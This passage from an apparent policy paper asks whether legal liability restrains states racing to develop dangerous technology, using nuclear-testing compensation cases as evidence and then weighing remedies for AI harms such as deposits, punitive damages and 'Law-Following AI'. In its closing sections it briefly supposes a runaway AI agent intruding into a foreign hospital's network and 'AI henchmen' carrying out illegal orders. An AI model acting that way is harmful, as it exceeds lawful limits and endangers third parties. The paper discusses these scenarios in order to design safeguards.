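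Liability has even less effect on a dictator. Shareholders or senior managers can restrain employees who expose a company to lawsuits, and voters can at least remove a government. An authoritarian leader may answer to nobody, and could never personally pay for the harm a war or a runaway AI agent might do. Posner and Sykes add that authoritarian governments can be very good at controlling junior officials when the leader wants it. So an authoritarian state might prevent accidents caused by careless staff, but not a reckless decision by its leader.

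### Nuclear tests: *Lucky Dragon No. 5*

Nuclear weapons testing offers a rough way to check these arguments. Governments were racing rivals to develop a technology they considered decisive, they kept their programmes secret, and fallout harmed people who had no say in those programmes.

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Radioactive ash fell on a Japanese tuna boat, *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, and its crew of 23. The radio operator died that September.

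American officials met on 17 March to discuss compensation, according to the State Department's *Injury to Japanese Fisherman by Bikini Explosion* (1954). They noted that the Federal Tort Claims Act did not cover claims arising in foreign countries. A lawyer from the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed the weapons, said it might be politically desirable to settle without regard to legal liability, and asked whether any money was available. A State Department official replied that American liability under international law could go further than the Act. A fund for diplomatic emergencies could provide only $25,000 to $30,000, so the officials turned to the president's emergency fund.

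The United States first offered $150,000 in compensation for the Bikini incident. Japan put its losses at $7,073,299, according to a telegram to the State Department (1954), and blamed the United States for setting too small a danger area and taking too few precautions. Drumright (1954) told the secretary of state in *Compensation for Japanese Injured in Bikini Incident* that only about $800,000 of this was for direct damage. The rest covered lost profits, lower fish prices and government spending. The American ambassador in Tokyo considered the problem "primarily political and not legal".

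By December the United States was ready to pay $2 million. Robertson (1954) explained in *Bikini Compensation* that Japan's new minority government had promised elections in March and would probably settle only on terms that helped it politically. According to another telegram to the State Department (1954), Japan's Foreign Office thought the United States was legally liable but did not want to press the point. In January 1955 the United States offered the money "ex gratia" and "without reference to the question of legal liability", in a note that the Tokyo embassy sent to the State Department (1955). Japan accepted the money in full settlement.

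About three-quarters of the money went to the tuna industry. The fishermen received roughly $5,500 each.

The $2 million came from the foreign aid budget, so the Atomic Energy Commission did not have to give up any tests to pay it. The payment was more than 13 times the first offer, which suggests that political pressure can make a government pay more. But the United States had enlarged the danger area soon after the accident, long before it agreed to pay, and it kept testing in the Marshall Islands until 1958. In another note, American officials offered to consider compensation for economic losses after a test series ended, but insisted that the tests were essential to defence.

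### The Marshall Islands Nuclear Claims Tribunal

The United States conducted 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. For most of that time it governed the islands under a UN trusteeship that obliged it to protect the inhabitants' health. After the Bravo test, it took two to three days to evacuate the people of Rongelap and other contaminated atolls. It never evacuated Ailuk, although officials knew that radiation there would exceed permitted limits. According to OHCHR's *Addressing the challenges and barriers to the full realization and enjoyment* (2024), a report by the UN human rights office, they judged that "the effort required" was too great for the health risk. This precaution would have taken fairly little effort, and nobody could have held those officials liable for skipping it.

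The islanders petitioned the UN in 1954 and 1956 to stop the tests, and the United States conducted 49 more after the second petition.

The United States accepted responsibility for compensation under an agreement that took effect in 1986, as the Marshall Islands became independent in association with it. It provided $150 million for a fund and received a "full and final settlement" of all claims. The agreement ended lawsuits that islanders had brought in American courts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Freely Associated States and Issues for Congress*. A Nuclear Claims Tribunal then decided what each claimant should receive.

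The Tribunal awarded more than $91 million for injuries and $2.3 billion for property, according to Briscoe (2025). It ran out of money in 2009, with about a quarter of the injury awards (more than $23 million) and almost all of the property awards ($2.2 billion) still unpaid, according to BenarNews' *UN report highlights scars of US nuclear testing in Marshall Islands*. OHCHR reports that no claimant was paid in full.

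In 2000 the Marshall Islands asked Congress for more money under a clause that allowed a request if new information made the settlement "manifestly inadequate", but did not oblige Congress to provide anything. The State Department concluded in 2004 that there was no legal basis for further payment, and Congress has never acted on the request. The US government says it has given affected communities about $850 million, including payments before 1986, and has described some of this money as ex gratia.

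A new agreement, which Congress approved in 2024, includes a $700 million trust fund for several purposes, including addressing the legacy of the tests. Nuclear compensation had reportedly held up the negotiations. The Marshall Islands had more bargaining power than in 1986 because the islands are important to American defence in the Pacific and the United States was worried about Chinese influence in the region. OHCHR points out that the new money is not presented as reparation.

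### *Allen v. United States* and the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act

The United States also exploded about 100 nuclear weapons above ground in Nevada between 1951 and 1962. In *Allen v. United States*, nearly 1,200 people sued over cancers and deaths they blamed on the fallout. A federal judge tried 24 of the claims first. In 1984 he found that officials had negligently failed to warn and monitor people living downwind, and awarded about $2.66 million in ten of the claims. An appeals court reversed him in 1987 under the discretionary function exception, so the claimants received nothing from the lawsuit.

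After the courts would not compensate the victims, Congress apologised to them and set fixed payments in the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990, starting at $50,000 for people who had lived downwind. Claimants had to show that they had lived or worked in a listed place during a specified period and had later developed a listed disease, but not that radiation had caused it. Uranium miners could also claim.

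According to RNZ (2023), New Zealand's public broadcaster, the programme began with $100 million and had paid out more than $2 billion by 2023 because Congress added money whenever it was needed. The Marshall Islands had a fixed $150 million, although the tests there were more than 90 times as powerful in total as those in Nevada. This contrast fits the view that officials respond to votes, since people in Utah and Nevada elect members of Congress and Marshall Islanders do not. Part of the difference may also be due to the final settlement the islands' government had agreed to, though a small territory negotiating its independence was in a weak position to refuse.

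The programme expired in June 2024, and supporters failed to renew it that year. In July 2025 Congress revived it as part of a large tax and spending law. The new version pays downwinders $100,000, covers more of the western states, and accepts claims until the end of 2027. It also covers people who lived near the bomb programme's radioactive waste in Missouri, whose senator Josh Hawley had campaigned for the renewal. It does not cover the Marshall Islanders.

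### French tests and the International Court of Justice

France tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over French Polynesia from 1966. Australia and New Zealand sued in the International Court of Justice in 1973 to stop the tests, but they did not ask for money. While the cases were pending, the Court told France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on the two countries. France refused to take part in the proceedings and carried out more tests that year and the next.

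In 1974 French leaders announced that future tests would take place underground. That December the Court held that these public statements legally bound France, so there was nothing left to decide. It never ruled on whether the tests had been lawful, and neither country received compensation. France did stop atmospheric testing, but the Court's part in that is hard to measure, because the lawsuits came on top of years of protest in the Pacific and French engineers were by then ready to test underground.

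France continued underground nuclear testing until 1996. In 1985 its agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship preparing to protest against the tests, in Auckland harbour and killed a photographer. New Zealand wanted at least $9 million, and France would pay no more than $4 million. The two governments agreed to accept a ruling by the UN Secretary-General, who set the amount at $7 million in 1986, and France paid. France had a clear legal obligation to pay for the attack, but it could do so without giving up any tests.

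A 2010 law finally offered compensation to people with cancers linked to France's nuclear tests. The authorities rejected almost every claim at first, because the law excluded cases where the risk from radiation was "negligible". Parliament removed that exclusion in 2017, and far more claims then succeeded.

In 2014 the Marshall Islands filed cases against all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate disarmament, again without asking for money. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan could proceed, because the other six had not consented to the Court's authority. In 2016 the Court dismissed all three, holding that the Marshall Islands had no legal dispute with these states when it sued them. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it.

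### Did anyone pay because they had to?

| Case | What claimants wanted | What a court or tribunal awarded | What the state paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, 1954 | $7.07 million | No court decided | $2 million |
| Marshall Islands Tribunal | Compensation for illness and land | Over $91 million for injuries and $2.3 billion for property | About three-quarters of the injury awards and almost nothing for property |
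| *Allen v. United States* | Damages for cancers and deaths | $2.66 million, reversed on appeal | Nothing |
| Radiation Exposure Compensation Act | Fixed sums | No court needed | Over $2 billion by 2023 |
| *Rainbow Warrior* | At least $9 million | $7 million | $7 million |
| International Court of Justice, 1974 | An end to the tests | No ruling on the tests | Nothing |
| International Court of Justice, 2016 | Disarmament talks | Claims dismissed | Nothing |

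Most of this money came from political decisions. The largest programme came after the victims had lost a lawsuit, and the Japanese settlement explicitly avoided the question of liability. The United States did accept a legal duty to compensate the Marshall Islanders, but the amount was negotiated and did not increase when the Tribunal awarded more.

Legal claims still had some influence on these choices. The officials who dealt with the *Lucky Dragon* knew that international law might make the United States liable. The *Allen* trial put evidence of official negligence on the public record six years before Congress acted. In both cases the law probably made paying nothing more embarrassing, which is roughly how Posner and Sykes expect liability to affect governments.

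There is much less evidence that payment changed the testing. Apart from the *Lucky Dragon* settlement, the American payments for fallout mostly came decades after the tests that caused it. The United States stopped testing in the atmosphere because of a 1963 treaty with the Soviet Union and Britain. The treaty moved all three countries' tests underground at the same time, so none of them gave the others an advantage. Public alarm about fallout helped produce the treaty, but fear of having to compensate victims seems to have played little part.

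Governments racing in the 1950s skipped even cheap precautions, such as evacuating Ailuk, but they had almost no reason to think that anyone could force them to pay. Their behaviour therefore does not show how they would have responded to a real threat of a multibillion-dollar bill.

### Measures that work before the harm

Liability cannot deter a state from risking human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or collect damages. Even for smaller disasters, a state in a race may need a stronger deterrent than the prospect of paying damages.

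Shavell suggests remedies for companies with too few assets, including compulsory insurance, safety regulation, criminal penalties, and liability for whoever controls the company. Most of these depend on a government with authority over the injurer, so they are hard to apply when the injurer is a state. Trout's indemnity programme has the same difficulty in version 1, where State A's own agency runs the AI agent, because State A would be paying the fee to itself.

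Rival states could instead each deposit money with a neutral country before running dangerous systems, which would remove most of the doubt about collecting. In the example without the race, if State A were certain to lose a $30 billion deposit after a disaster, the precaution would be worth $1.2 billion, more than it costs. This assumes that State A's officials value the deposit at nearly its full amount, and a prize of $500 billion could easily outweigh the deposit.

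Another possibility is to punish officials personally. Posner and Sykes think international criminal liability can be justified for leaders whom nothing else restrains. But such liability suits deliberate atrocities better than accidents, and neither the United States nor China has joined the International Criminal Court.

Weil has proposed making AI companies pay punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been catastrophes. The company would bear some of the cost of a disaster that it could never pay for. Trout objects that courts would struggle to estimate how closely a small accident was related to a catastrophe, and that companies might prefer to spend money on lawyers. Applying the proposal to a state would also raise the usual problems of immunity and collecting damages.

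In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose changing the AI system itself. They want the law to require AI agents in high-stakes settings, above all in government, to refuse illegal orders and to avoid illegal methods when carrying out lawful ones. They propose this partly because immunity so often protects governments from lawsuits afterwards. They also worry about replacing human staff, some of whom would refuse to break the law, with "AI henchmen" that would do whatever they were told.

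Earlier writers on this idea mostly imagined programmers translating a few laws into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary because AI systems can read statutes and court decisions and reason about them in ordinary language. An agent could look up the relevant law before acting and consult a lawyer in hard cases.

More than 40 scholars discussed the proposal in Cambridge in August 2025. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports that they disagreed about how well liability would work for private companies, but few disputed that it would deter governments' AI agents less than it deters human officials. An official may fear prison, disgrace or a hostile congressional hearing, and may have a conscience. By default, an AI agent built only to do what its user wants would have none of these reasons to obey the law.

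The proposal would help in version 1 if State A's law protected foreign hospitals and the agent recognised that it was about to enter a foreign hospital's network. It would help less if the agent spread without recognising where it was. It would not help at all if State A's law allowed the intrusion, unless State A also required the agent to follow international law. Developers also do not yet know how to make AI agents reliably do what their users intend, and making agents reliably obey the law is unlikely to be much easier.

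Like other precautions, law-following design costs money, and commanders may regard an agent that sometimes refuses orders as a handicap against a rival whose agents never do. State A's legislature could reduce the temptation to leave out the safeguard by refusing to fund agents without it, ideally before a crisis. If State A and its rival both adopted the requirement, neither would fall behind because of it, as with the 1963 nuclear test ban. But neither could easily check what the other's secret AI agents would refuse to do, whereas the parties to the test ban could detect each other's atmospheric explosions from a distance.
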